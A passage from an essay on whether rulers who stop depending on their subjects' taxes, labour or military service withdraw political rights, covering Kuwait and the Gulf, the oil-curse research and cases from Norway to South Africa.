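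Gulf rulers have only partly replaced citizens as soldiers. Before 1990, stateless residents known as *bidoon* ("without") filled most of the lower ranks of Kuwait's army. Most of them did not gain citizenship through their service, and after the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91 the government dismissed many of them as suspected collaborators. Since then Kuwait has relied mainly on the United States to deter invasion.

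Other Gulf rulers have hired or borrowed troops they could use against their own people. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni and most Bahraini citizens are Shi'a, so the family has recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere into the security forces. When mass protests threatened the family in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sent forces to help. At about the same time, the UAE hired several hundred Colombians, whose possible tasks included putting down revolts. Unlike al-Mu'tasim's Turks, these soldiers have not tried to choose the ruler, perhaps because they serve alongside citizen forces that members of the ruling families command.

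### Why Kuwait had a parliament and the UAE did not

By 1960 oil had made Kuwait's ruler independent of his subjects' taxes. Yet within three years he had accepted a constitution and an elected National Assembly with real power. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb attributes this to a threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent in June 1961, Iraq claimed its territory within a week, and British troops arrived to defend Kuwait. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, also needed to show Kuwaitis and other Arab governments that his country was more than a family's oil property under British guard, and an elected parliament helped him do that.

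If Herb is right, the emir needed Kuwaitis' support even though he did not need their money or labour. They could have withheld that support by welcoming Iraq or by staying silent. This gave them leverage, because oil could not replace their support.

Unlike Kuwait's rulers, the UAE's founders did not face a neighbour that claimed their whole country when they formed a federation in 1971. They set up a Federal National Council that can only advise, and at first they appointed all its members. Kuwait and the UAE had similar oil wealth per citizen, so oil alone cannot explain why only Kuwait had a strong parliament.

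A foreign threat does not always have this effect. Iran seized three islands from two of the emirates two days before the federation began, and no parliament followed. The ruler's character probably mattered too. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* notes that Abdullah al-Salim had chaired the council of 1938. He may therefore have wanted a parliament even without a foreign threat. His successors suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986.

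The second suspension supports Herb's explanation. A strong movement for democracy had failed to restore the parliament before Iraq invaded in August 1990. In October the exiled ruling family met prominent Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah and promised to restore the constitution in return for their support. The United States also pressed the emir after its army helped free Kuwait, and the country held elections in October 1992.

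Kuwait's first electorate consisted of men, mainly from families settled there since 1920, and parliament did not give women the vote until 2005. The government had no new need for women's taxes or military service that year, but it had come to support the reform, and women had campaigned for it for decades.

Herb also argues that Kuwait's parliament affected the country's economy. Most Kuwaiti voters work for the state, so they gain little from new private businesses that mainly employ foreigners. They have elected members who protect public jobs and subsidies. The UAE's rulers own large businesses and did not have to consult voters, so they built an economy around trade, property and tourism, and citizens became a small minority.

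Kuwaitis already had a say in government and used it to avoid taxes, unlike the taxpayers Tilly describes, who gained their say by paying them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that members of parliament refused to adopt a value-added tax that the Gulf states had agreed on in 2017, and blocked cuts to public wages and subsidies.

### The suspension of 2024

Sheikh Mishal became emir of Kuwait in December 2023 and dissolved parliament in February 2024. Voters elected a similar one in April, and the opposition won 29 of the 50 elected seats. On 10 May, before it met, he dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Brown (2024), in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation*, points out that one of the suspended articles forbade him to suspend the others, and that his order repeated the wording of the 1976 order almost exactly.

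The emir blamed corruption and deadlock, and many Kuwaitis agreed that the system was not working. Elected members and appointed cabinets had fought constantly, and the country had held ten elections in 18 years. Parliament had also refused since 2017 to renew the law that let the government borrow. The emir issued a new one by decree in March 2025, allowing debt of up to 30 billion dinars, or about $97 billion.

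He also had a family reason to suspend parliament. It had the right to approve his choice of crown prince, and observers expected it to demand concessions in return. Three weeks later, he named an heir without seeking its approval.

Oil had made the government independent of taxpayers long before 2024, so it alone cannot explain the timing of the suspension. Low oil prices may have contributed, since they left the government short of cash and made parliament's refusal to allow borrowing a bigger problem. But oil income probably made the suspension easier, because the emir could close parliament without risking his revenue. Philip II of Spain, by contrast, needed the cities to collect his taxes.

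Public opposition has been muted. The emir promised to appoint a committee within six months to propose constitutional changes, but had not done so by late 2025. In September 2026 the Court of Cassation sentenced several former MPs to prison and overturned the acquittals of 15 other defendants, most of them also former MPs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026). The charges included challenging the emir's authority and spreading false news. Some of the cases arose from posts criticising compulsory fingerprint and face scans.

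Parliament may still return. Brown notes that rulers restored it after both earlier suspensions, having failed to amend the constitution. Arab Center Washington DC adds that public pressure took several years to build each time.

### Losing citizenship

In recent years, Kuwait's government has also been reducing the number of citizens. By October 2026, it had withdrawn nationality from more than 50,000 people, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). That is roughly one citizen in thirty. It withdrew nationality from another 33 in early December (Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026)).

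The Kuwaiti government says it is dealing with forgery and fraud, but many of those who have lost their citizenship are women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men, often decades ago. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also lists political opponents, dual nationals and leading members of tribes that have supported the opposition. Gulf media reported that a billionaire businessman also lost his citizenship in October.

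A new nationality law in May 2026 widened the government's power to take citizenship even from Kuwaitis by origin, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). People who lose their nationality can lose access to jobs, housing, schools and health care, and some become stateless. In August the cabinet approved further changes that bar naturalised citizens and their descendants from voting, standing for election or accepting appointment to any representative body (The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026)). The ban has little practical effect for now because there is no parliament to elect, but it will shrink the electorate if parliament returns.

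Oil gives Kuwait's government a financial reason to want fewer citizens. In a country that relies on taxes, a new citizen usually brings in revenue. In Kuwait each citizen has a claim on a fixed source of income, so other citizens may welcome fewer claimants. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes an analyst who thinks that saving on welfare was probably one motive for withdrawing citizenship and that nationalist feeling made the withdrawals popular. Al-Monitor reports that Kuwait is meanwhile trying to attract rich foreigners as residents.

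Kuwait has had oil wealth for more than seventy years without withdrawing citizenship on this scale, so the financial motive cannot be the whole explanation. The emir began the mass withdrawals in 2024, the year he suspended parliament. Elected members would probably have fought hard for constituents who lost their nationality.

### Elections, conscription and taxes elsewhere in the Gulf

Qatar gave up legislative elections soon after it began them. Under its 2003 constitution, voters were to elect 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council, but the government did not hold the first election until October 2021. The rules excluded many members of a large tribe, who protested. In November 2024 about 91 per cent of voters, by the official count, approved an amendment that let the emir appoint the whole council again. The emir argued that elections had set families and tribes against one another.

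In the same period, several Gulf states began to ask more of their citizens. Qatar and the UAE introduced conscription for young men in 2014. Kuwait passed a law in 2015 to bring it back, and the first recruits started in 2017. Asal, Conrad and Toronto studied more than 100 countries over 200 years in *I Want You! The Determinants of Military Conscription* and found that states in wars or long rivalries are more likely to conscript. That fits the Gulf states, which were worried about Iran and one another. Governments also hoped that service would make young men more disciplined and patriotic.

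Conscription has not clearly led Gulf rulers to share power since 2014. Qatar ended elections ten years after it began conscription, and Kuwait's emir suspended parliament seven years after the first call-up. The UAE let more people vote for half of its advisory council, increasing the electorate from about 6,600 in 2006 to 129,000 in 2011 and nearly 400,000 in 2023. But the largest proportional increase came in 2011, during the Arab uprisings and before conscription, so fear of unrest is a better explanation for it. These cases are only weak evidence about conscription's effects, because service was short, the armies were small and foreign allies still provided much of the defence.

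Taxes have not brought Gulf citizens a say in government either. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 per cent in 2020, after the pandemic cut oil revenue. The UAE began taxing company profits in 2023. Kuwait's government, ruling by decree, imposed a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinational companies from 2025. Oman plans to introduce the region's first personal income tax in 2028, charging 5 per cent on high incomes only.

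The Gulf's taxes may be too light or too recent for citizens to have bargained over political rights. Governments have also avoided depending on citizens by taxing companies and consumption. In the UAE, most of the shoppers who pay value-added tax are foreigners, who cannot ask for a vote in return. Saudi Arabia compensated poorer citizens with money instead of political rights, starting a monthly allowance just before its value-added tax began.

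### The war with Iran

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran attacked several Arab states. The attacks continued into July, when the UAE condemned new ones on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Kuwaiti Politics news*. The war threatened the oil income and American protection that had let Gulf rulers do without their citizens. Kuwait exports its oil by sea through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran, and American protection did not prevent the attacks.

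Kuwait's rulers made concessions when Iraq threatened them in 1961 and after it invaded in 1990. In 2026, however, the government took political rights from naturalised citizens in the same summer as the attacks. One possible reason is that Iran did not claim Kuwait as its own territory, so the emir had less need to prove that Kuwaitis wanted an independent state under his family. People can also rally to a government during a missile attack without being offered any concession.

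A loss of oil exports would not quickly force the emir to bargain over taxes, because Kuwait has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, built from past oil revenue. During the Iraqi occupation, when the country exported no oil, the government in exile used its foreign investments to support Kuwaitis abroad and help pay for the war.

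## Does oil hinder democracy? The evidence across countries

The Gulf monarchies have plenty of oil and allow their subjects few political rights, but they also have much else in common, including their religion and the survival of their ruling families. To separate the effect of oil from these other influences, political scientists have compared more than a hundred countries. They disagree about whether there is a political resource curse, in which oil or mineral income makes a country less democratic or keeps it from becoming democratic. The evidence suggests that since about 1980 oil has helped dictatorships last. It is much less clear whether oil also brings down democracies.

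### Mahdavy's rentier state

The modern idea of the rentier state, one funded mainly by outside income, comes from a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. As Smith and Waldner summarise his argument in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, oil production had little connection with the rest of Iran's economy, so the government could collect the oil money without involving most Iranians. It could then expand without taxing them, bribe groups that put pressure on it and use force against its opponents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation".

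A revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979, even though his government was earning far more from oil than it had when Mahdavy wrote. The sociologist Theda Skocpol pointed out that the Shah, relying on oil, had not allied himself with any independent social class.

Most early research dealt with the Middle East, where almost every oil-rich government had been authoritarian since independence. Researchers had no oil-rich democracies to compare them with, so they could not tell whether oil was the reason.

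### Ross's study of 113 countries

Ross (2001) made the first careful statistical test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 (complete dictatorship) to 10 (full democracy) and measured its reliance on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He looked at whether countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later. His model allowed for each country's previous score, its average income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the group of rich Western countries.

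Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross estimated that a country as reliant on them as Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference fits Mahdavy's theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them rather than to the government.

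Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. To find the net effect, Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross considered three ways in which oil might hinder democracy:

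1. **Low taxes and patronage.** A government with oil money can tax people lightly and give its supporters jobs and favours. It can also prevent independent groups from forming.
2. **Repression.** It can afford more soldiers and police.
3. **A failure to modernise.** Growth usually moves people into skilled jobs and gives them more education, which makes it easier for them to organise and bargain. Oil can make a country richer without these changes.

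The evidence was best for taxes and patronage. Countries that raised more of their revenue by taxing goods, income and profits were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17 per cent. The link also weakened when Ross measured taxes two or three years before democracy instead of one. Countries with high government spending were less democratic, but allowing for spending reduced oil's effect by only 7 per cent. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

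The results on repression were mixed. Oil exporters had larger military budgets, but soldiers did not make up a larger share of their workforce. Allowing for military spending reduced oil's effect on democracy by 6 per cent.

Ross tested eleven measures of modernisation. Countries with more of their workers in industry tended to be more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of industrial jobs. Education, life expectancy and the share of people living in cities made no significant difference. He described his results on all three mechanisms as suggestive, partly because many countries had not reported the figures he needed.

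### Comparing each country with itself

Countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. Suppose a country with oil scores 2 for democracy and a country without it scores 8. If the first country also scored 2 before anyone found oil there, something else must explain the six-point gap, even though comparing the two countries would make oil appear to be the cause.

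Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, to see whether it became less democratic as its oil income rose. The version they published in 2011 covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no such pattern. If anything, countries became slightly more democratic as their oil income grew. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and concluded that these resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

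Ross had already reported a sign of this problem in 2001. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Comparing a country with its own past can also mislead. If an oil country's democracy score rises from 2 to 3 while similar countries without oil go from 2 to 6, oil may have held it back even though it has become more democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) made this objection to the study of 53 countries in *The Big Oil Change*. Haber and Menaldo had also compared oil producers with their neighbours, but Andersen and Ross had a second objection that applied to all of Haber and Menaldo's work.

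### The change after 1980

Andersen and Ross argued that data going back to 1800 hid a recent change. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 prices) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006 there were 49. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they calculated how often countries became democratic:

| Period | Annual chance without significant oil | Annual chance with at least $100 of oil per person |
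|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Only the difference after 1980 is statistically significant. A dictatorship with a 3.7 per cent chance of becoming democratic each year has a 56 per cent chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with 29 per cent if the annual chance is 1.56 per cent. Among countries producing at least $500 of oil per person, the annual rate was 0.74 per cent, which gives a 15 per cent chance over the same period.

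Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them, most often between 1973 and 1976, when oil prices also rose sharply. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. Oil income can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if he receives it, as the Spanish crown received a fifth of American silver. The same would apply to AI income, which might go mainly to companies.

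This explanation is plausible, but Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove it without better data on when each country took control of its oil. Their figures also allow another explanation, that oil had fewer transitions to prevent before 1980 because few dictatorships of any kind were becoming democratic. Oil producers became democratic at about the same rate before and after 1980, while the rate elsewhere more than doubled as dictatorships fell in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa. A stronger test would check whether the curse began earlier in countries that nationalised their oil earlier.

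The estimated effect also depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. If it was 1980, an extra $2,618 of annual oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it was 1984, the same increase lowers the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross estimate that even among authoritarian oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy scores.

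In a 2011 study of 48 oil producers, Kristopher Ramsay took another approach to the problem of lasting differences between countries. A natural disaster in another part of the world can change the price of oil, and so a country's oil income, without otherwise affecting its politics. Ramsay used such disasters to predict oil income between 1968 and 2002, and found that higher oil income led to less democracy. Haber and Menaldo doubted the method because large exporters often change their production to keep prices steady.

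### Missing figures from dictatorships

Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any observation with a missing figure. Lall shows in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that this practice removed, on average, two-thirds of the available observations from Haber and Menaldo's main analyses. The analyses lost data on 33 oil-producing dictatorships, including every major producer that had never become democratic. If oil does hinder democracy, the effect would be easiest to see in these countries.

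Lall filled the gaps using multiple imputation. A computer program uses the available figures to estimate several plausible values for each missing one. The researcher repeats the analysis with each set of values and combines the results, so the final result reflects uncertainty about the missing data.

When Lall filled the gaps, Haber and Menaldo's slight link between oil and greater democracy disappeared. The harmful effect that Andersen and Ross had found after 1980 remained and grew by more than a third. But the effect in Ross's 2001 study shrank to less than a quarter of its size, and was no longer statistically significant once Lall allowed for each country's region. Ross's data had left out many dictatorships with little or no oil, which made oil look more harmful than it was.

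Lall's results therefore support a curse that began around 1980, but not Ross's original evidence for one. Lall's analysis covers the same countries and years as Andersen and Ross's, so it is not an independent test of their claim. It also relies heavily on estimates. In the analysis of oil income, the program had to fill in at least one figure for about four in ten observations.

Missing data also affect attempts to combine the research, because averaging studies does not remove an error that most of them share. In a meta-analysis of 29 studies, the political scientist Anar Ahmadov found that oil was associated with less democracy on average, though the strength of the link varied by region. Lall points out that 27 of the 29 studies had dealt with missing figures mainly by dropping observations.

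### Is the curse only Arabian?

Smith and Waldner argue that any oil curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while those of the Middle East have remained dictatorships. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy and then stalled. In South-East Asia, some oil dictatorships, such as Indonesia's, gave way to democracy, and others survived. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to each dictatorship's institutions and the groups that supported it.

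Smith and Waldner also think that the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics through survivorship bias. Researchers can only compare places that became independent countries. If oil helped a small monarchy stay independent, while similar monarchies without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours, the data will include only the oil-rich ones. Oil will then seem to have caused a form of government that was once common in the region. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find that oil hinders democracy.

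Ross had tested part of this idea in 2001 by controlling for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula. This cut his estimate of oil's effect by about 60 per cent, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. It was no longer significant after Lall filled in the missing data.

Comparing each country with itself after 1980 also leaves the question open. The Gulf monarchies kept their systems of government while much of the world became more democratic. They would count as evidence of an oil curse even if their rulers had survived for other reasons, such as large and united ruling families or foreign protection. Britain was protecting Kuwait's ruling family decades before oil income arrived.

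### Dictatorships that last and democracies that fail

A single democracy score can hide the difference between a dictatorship that survives and a democracy that collapses. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, separated the two by classifying each country as a democracy or a dictatorship. Their data cover 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, with 121 changes to democracy and 72 to dictatorship. They measured resource dependence as income from oil, gas, coal and metals relative to the size of the economy.

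Greater dependence made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. If a country with low dependence, such as Egypt, had a 5 per cent chance of being a democracy next year, doubling its dependence would lower that chance to 3.8 per cent. In democracies, greater dependence had no measurable effect on whether democracy survived. Wiens and colleagues expected this result, because citizens who already have strong institutions can watch how the government spends the money and vote that government out.

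They did not limit the analysis to comparing each country with itself over time, because half of the 166 countries never changed their type of government and would have dropped out. Their results could therefore still reflect lasting differences between countries. Every country they classed as highly dependent was a dictatorship, so the finding that democracies are safe comes from democracies with fairly modest resource income and cannot show what would happen to one that lived mainly on oil.

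Using data from Ross's 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, Lall instead found that oil made democracies more likely to fail after 1980. The result was statistically significant for countries with incomes below $5,000 per person but not for richer ones. The estimated effect was about the same size in both groups, so the data do not show that richer democracies are safer.

Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may instead have helped some new democracies survive in recent decades. Both sides can cite Venezuela, where oil money supported a stable democracy for decades after 1958 and later helped Hugo Chávez, first elected in 1998, weaken the courts, the opposition and the press.

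The better-supported claim is that oil helps dictatorships survive. Andersen and Ross and, separately, Lall found this effect only in the period after about 1980. Wiens and colleagues found it in data covering a much longer period, but did not test whether it changed over time. Smith and Waldner's objection may mean the effect holds mainly in Arabia. There is less agreement that oil destroys democracies. Most people under oil-rich dictatorships never had secure political rights, so these studies are better evidence about gaining rights than about losing them.

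### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

Norway was a democracy long before companies found a large oil field in its waters in 1969. It adopted a constitution in 1814, gave all men the vote in 1898 and extended it to women in 1913. When large-scale oil production began in Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, the small Central African country had been a dictatorship for most of the time since independence from Spain in 1968. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed thousands of people and drove many more abroad. His nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew and executed him in 1979.

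These are approximate figures for the mid-2020s:

| | Norway | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output per person | nearly $90,000 | $7,000 |
| Taxes as a share of the economy | 40% | 6% |
| Freedom House score for political rights and civil liberties | 99 out of 100 | 5 out of 100 |

Norwegian voters kept control of the oil money. The state takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Parliament decides how much to spend each year, with a guideline of about 3 per cent of the fund's value. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their incomes and purchases, so oil has mainly been a windfall for a government that continues to need its taxpayers.

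In Equatorial Guinea, annual output per person rose from a few hundred dollars before the oil boom to nearly $20,000 at its height. Yet a 2006 survey found that about 77 per cent of people lived below the national poverty line. President Obiang's family and associates took much of the money. In 2017 a French court convicted his son, the country's vice-president, of embezzling public funds. Elections gave people no way to object. Official results gave Obiang about 95 per cent of the vote in 2022, and his party and its allies won every seat in parliament.

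Norway and Equatorial Guinea fit the idea that institutions already in place decide what oil does to political rights. But Norway was also richer and better educated before it found oil, and has never depended on oil nearly as much as Equatorial Guinea has. Wiens and colleagues put Norway among countries where resource income has averaged between 3 and 8 per cent of the economy, and Equatorial Guinea in their highest group, with at least 25 per cent. Any of these differences could help explain why the two countries turned out so differently.

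Obiang also avoided depending on his own people for protection. After his coup in 1979 he brought in several hundred Moroccan soldiers as a presidential guard. Like al-Mu'tasim's Turks, they had no local family or clan loyalties. In 2024, according to press reports, Russia sent up to 200 military instructors to help protect him. Oil has made foreign guards easier to afford, but Obiang first used them more than a decade before the oil boom.

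## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In every case so far, someone with power came to need less of what ordinary people had supplied. The "how long" column below gives the time between that change and its main effects. The last column gives the best explanation for those effects other than falling need.

| Case | What rulers stopped needing | What replaced it | Who lost or kept what | How long | Strongest rival explanation |
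|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Citizens' war tax, later most Italian soldiers | Income from the empire, provincial recruits | Citizens gained a secret ballot, then lost the election of magistrates | 180 years | Rivalry among nobles and civil war |
| Han China | Trained peasant conscripts | Professionals, convicts and nomads | Peasants, who had no vote, lost military training; landowners gained | At once for training; about 160 years until a frontier general seized the capital | Landowners were already strong |
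| Abbasid caliphate | Arab and Khurasani troops | Turkish soldiers, many bought as slaves | Older troops lost pay and influence | Under 10 years; 28 until Turks killed a caliph | Civil war had already split the old army |
| Castile | The Cortes's consent before spending | Silver and the loans it made possible | The Cortes won terms, then stopped meeting | About 115 years | The towns lacked the nobles' support |
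| Hesse-Kassel | About half of tax revenue | Foreign subsidies | The diet survived with less control over money | Over a century | The diet's members profited |
| Barbados | White servants' labour | Enslaved Africans | Poor whites lost wages and never gained the vote | About 20 years for unskilled wages | Former servants could rarely get land |
| Poor whites in the cotton states | Some of their labour | Hired slaves | They lost wages but gained the vote | Decades before 1860 | States and parties competed for them |
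| Black southerners | Their votes, for national Republicans | Majorities won elsewhere | They lost the vote | 13 to 31 years after Reconstruction | Planters wanted control of their workers |
| Scottish Highlands | Fighters, recruits and kelp workers | State protection, sheep | Tenants lost farms; remaining crofters won security | 60 years to the main evictions, 140 to the Crofters Act | Population, debt and sheep prices |
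| Democracies after the draft | Most conscripts | Volunteers and precise weapons | Citizens kept the vote; top tax rates fell | No loss of the vote in 15 to 66 years | Economic troubles and new ideas explain the tax cuts |
| Kuwait | Merchants' taxes, most citizens' labour | Oil, migrants and foreign allies | Citizens gained a parliament, then lost it | Created 17 years after oil exports began, suspended in 2024 | Threats from Iraq and disputes within the political system |

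The table leaves out Norway, whose government still needed taxpayers after it found oil, and Equatorial Guinea, which was already a dictatorship before its oil boom.

People lost a recognised say in government in only four cases: Rome, Castile, Black southerners and Kuwait. None of the four clearly shows that people lost their say because rulers stopped needing them. Rome's elections lasted for 180 years after the war tax ended, and Castile's Cortes met most regularly while silver was plentiful. Southern planters still needed the Black workers whose votes they wanted to take away. Kuwait got its parliament after oil had already ended the emir's dependence on taxpayers. More often, people lost land, pay or influence, which a ruler could take without abolishing an institution.

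### Who lost influence first

Groups that had bargained directly with the ruler often lost influence before anyone else. Kuwait's merchants and the Abbasids' Khurasani officers are the clearest examples. At Rome, the landowners who collected the war tax lost their public role as soon as the tax ended, but it is hard to say how much power they lost with it. Tan finds that once plebeians had secure access to the consulship, the collectors never again blocked the tax to force a concession. They had not openly used this leverage for about 175 years when they lost it.

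Several groups kept or gained power even when rulers depended less on their subjects. The Castilian cities dealt directly with Philip II and won their best terms when his silver income was near its peak. The Hessian diet kept its role, Chinese landowners gained power under the Later Han, and the Tahirid family went on governing Khurasan after the caliph had replaced other Khurasani soldiers.

In most of these exceptions, the ruler still needed the group for something else. Philip needed the cities to collect taxes, the Han court needed landowners to keep order, and the caliph needed someone to govern Khurasan. A group seems to have been in most danger when the ruler had replaced the only thing it offered him. The pattern is partly true by definition, because people who never had any influence could not be the first to lose it.

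### Replacements that took power

The Abbasid caliphs' Turkish soldiers are the best example of replacements becoming a new power. They killed caliphs and decided who could inherit. According to *Tabari Volume 34*, a translation of part of al-Tabari's chronicle, they made al-Muntasir remove his two brothers from the succession. Egypt's mamluks went further and took the throne.

Han China also fits the pattern, though the change was slower there. The historian Rafe de Crespigny writes that the Later Han kept conscription and training in the frontier districts after ending them elsewhere. This left much of the empire's military skill on the frontier, and a frontier general deposed the emperor in 189.

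Most of the other groups that replaced subjects as workers or soldiers never took power. Enslaved workers took power in Saint-Domingue but not in Barbados or the cotton states, where owners kept most of them unarmed. Migrants do most of the work in the Gulf but have almost no political influence. Hired soldiers did not seize power from George III, the rulers of the UAE or the president of Equatorial Guinea. The Colombians in the UAE and the Moroccans in Equatorial Guinea numbered only in the hundreds, and George III's German troops were fighting across the Atlantic.

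The danger therefore came mainly from soldiers who made up much of a ruler's army and were close enough to reach him. Silver, oil and sheep posed no such danger themselves, though an outsider who protects a ruler's income may gain influence. Britain, for example, helped Kuwait's sheikh close the merchants' council partly to protect oil concessions.

### Rights that lasted

Formal rights often outlasted the need that may have produced them. Roman citizens went on electing magistrates, the Cortes went on meeting, and no established democracy has withdrawn the vote after ending conscription. In each case someone still had a use for the institution. Roman nobles needed votes to defeat one another, Philip II needed the Cortes to approve taxes, and modern parties need voters.

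Black southerners are the main exception. Most of them lost the vote within 40 years of the Fifteenth Amendment. Qatar held one election to its national council and then abolished such elections. Kuwait's first merchants' council lasted about six months, even though the sheikh still had little oil income. These rights were all new, and their holders had powerful opponents. Older rights may be safer because more people have come to rely on them, but Kuwait's parliament was 61 years old when the emir suspended it in 2024.

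A right can also remain in law after it has stopped giving people much power. The Fifteenth Amendment remained part of the Constitution while southern states kept Black men from voting. The Hessian diet went on meeting while the landgrave spent foreign money that the diet did not control. Tan argued in his early work that the same was true of Roman voters, though their later gains are evidence against this.

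### Threats and divided elites

A ruler who faces an invasion may need people he could previously ignore. Kuwait's ruling family accepted a parliament when Iraq threatened the country and, after Iraq invaded, promised to restore it. The Cortes won better terms after Philip II lost his Armada, and French officials in Saint-Domingue freed slaves when they needed them against Spain and Britain. Divisions among the powerful can have the same effect. Republicans in Congress gave Black southerners the vote in 1867 partly because they needed support against the Democrats.

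In other cases, people gained little or nothing when their rulers faced a threat. Planters in Barbados bought soldiers instead of giving poor white men the vote. Rome's rulers brought back the war tax in 43 BC and collected it by threatening to confiscate property. Kuwait's government took political rights from naturalised citizens the same summer Iran attacked the country. In Abbasid Iraq, quarrels over the succession gave soldiers leverage but gave very little to anyone else.

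A threat seems to help people only if the ruler can neither force them to serve nor quickly replace them. People can also lose the leverage they get from a divided elite when one side wins, as Black southerners did.

### Paid, ignored or removed

Rulers mostly paid, ignored or removed the people they no longer needed. Kuwait's rulers paid their citizens and Rome's paid the poor. Barbadian planters largely ignored former servants, except when they wanted them in the militia, and Highland landlords removed their tenants. Few cases could contradict this pattern, because these choices cover almost everything a ruler can do short of sharing power. Even so, crofters won legal security in 1886, and poor white southerners gained the vote as their labour lost value.

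Payment also doesn't show that a ruler has stopped needing people. The Han government relied on small farmers for taxes and soldiers, and the textbook chapter *The Han Dynasty, 202 BCE* describes how it tried to keep them in business with low taxes, relief in hard times and better farming methods.

Rulers were most likely to pay people they no longer needed when they had money to spare and those people could still cause trouble, as in Rome, where a hungry crowd was close to the Senate. They were most likely to remove people who occupied land that could be used in another way, as Highland tenants did.

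Rulers' payments to their subjects can themselves become a reason to remove those subjects, as may have happened in Kuwait's mass withdrawals of citizenship. There are only one or two cases of each kind, so this is mostly a guess.

### South Africa, where workers gained leverage

In two further cases, by contrast, the rulers came to need more from ordinary people. In South Africa, white-owned mines and farms had depended on Black workers since colonial times, but the state helped employers control those workers. Wood explains in *Forging Democracy from Below* that most Black people could not vote or own property, and needed an official pass to live in a city. A worker who lost his job for joining a union could lose his pass too, and the government could then banish him from the city. Wood reports in a related article, *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (2001), that African miners' real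 wages did not rise between 1911 and 1969, although the miners produced far more by the end.

As factories and other urban businesses grew, they brought more Black workers into the cities. Early in 1973, more than 60,000 workers, or 100,000 by some reports, went on strike in and around Durban. Maré, in *Half a century later*, notes that the law deliberately excluded Black African workers from its definition of an employee. They formed unions anyway, and these grew very quickly after the government began changing its labour laws in 1979.

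Strikes and protests made South Africa a bad place to invest. Wood cites a study by Heintz that attributes most of the fall in investment between 1971 and 1992 to growing political instability, measured by strikes and political detentions. One executive told her mining companies lost $150 million in a 1987 gold mine strike. Another said the government could outlaw an organisation but not the workers.

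Business leaders then pressured the government. In January 1985 all the main business organisations called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws. That September a group of executives met the leaders of the banned African National Congress (ANC) in Zambia. The government released Nelson Mandela and legalised the ANC in 1990. In 1994, 21 years after the Durban strikes, South Africans of every race voted in a national election. In return, the ANC accepted a market economy and constitutional protection for existing property, so Black South Africans gained the vote without a large redistribution of wealth.

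Besides need, the government was under pressure from uprisings in Black townships, foreign sanctions and the end of the Cold War. Wood argues that the protests partly caused the sanctions, citing a study which found that sanctions increased as more Black workers went on strike. She also thinks the government could have contained the revolt by force. If so, need probably mattered more than fear of revolt, because force could not make anyone invest.

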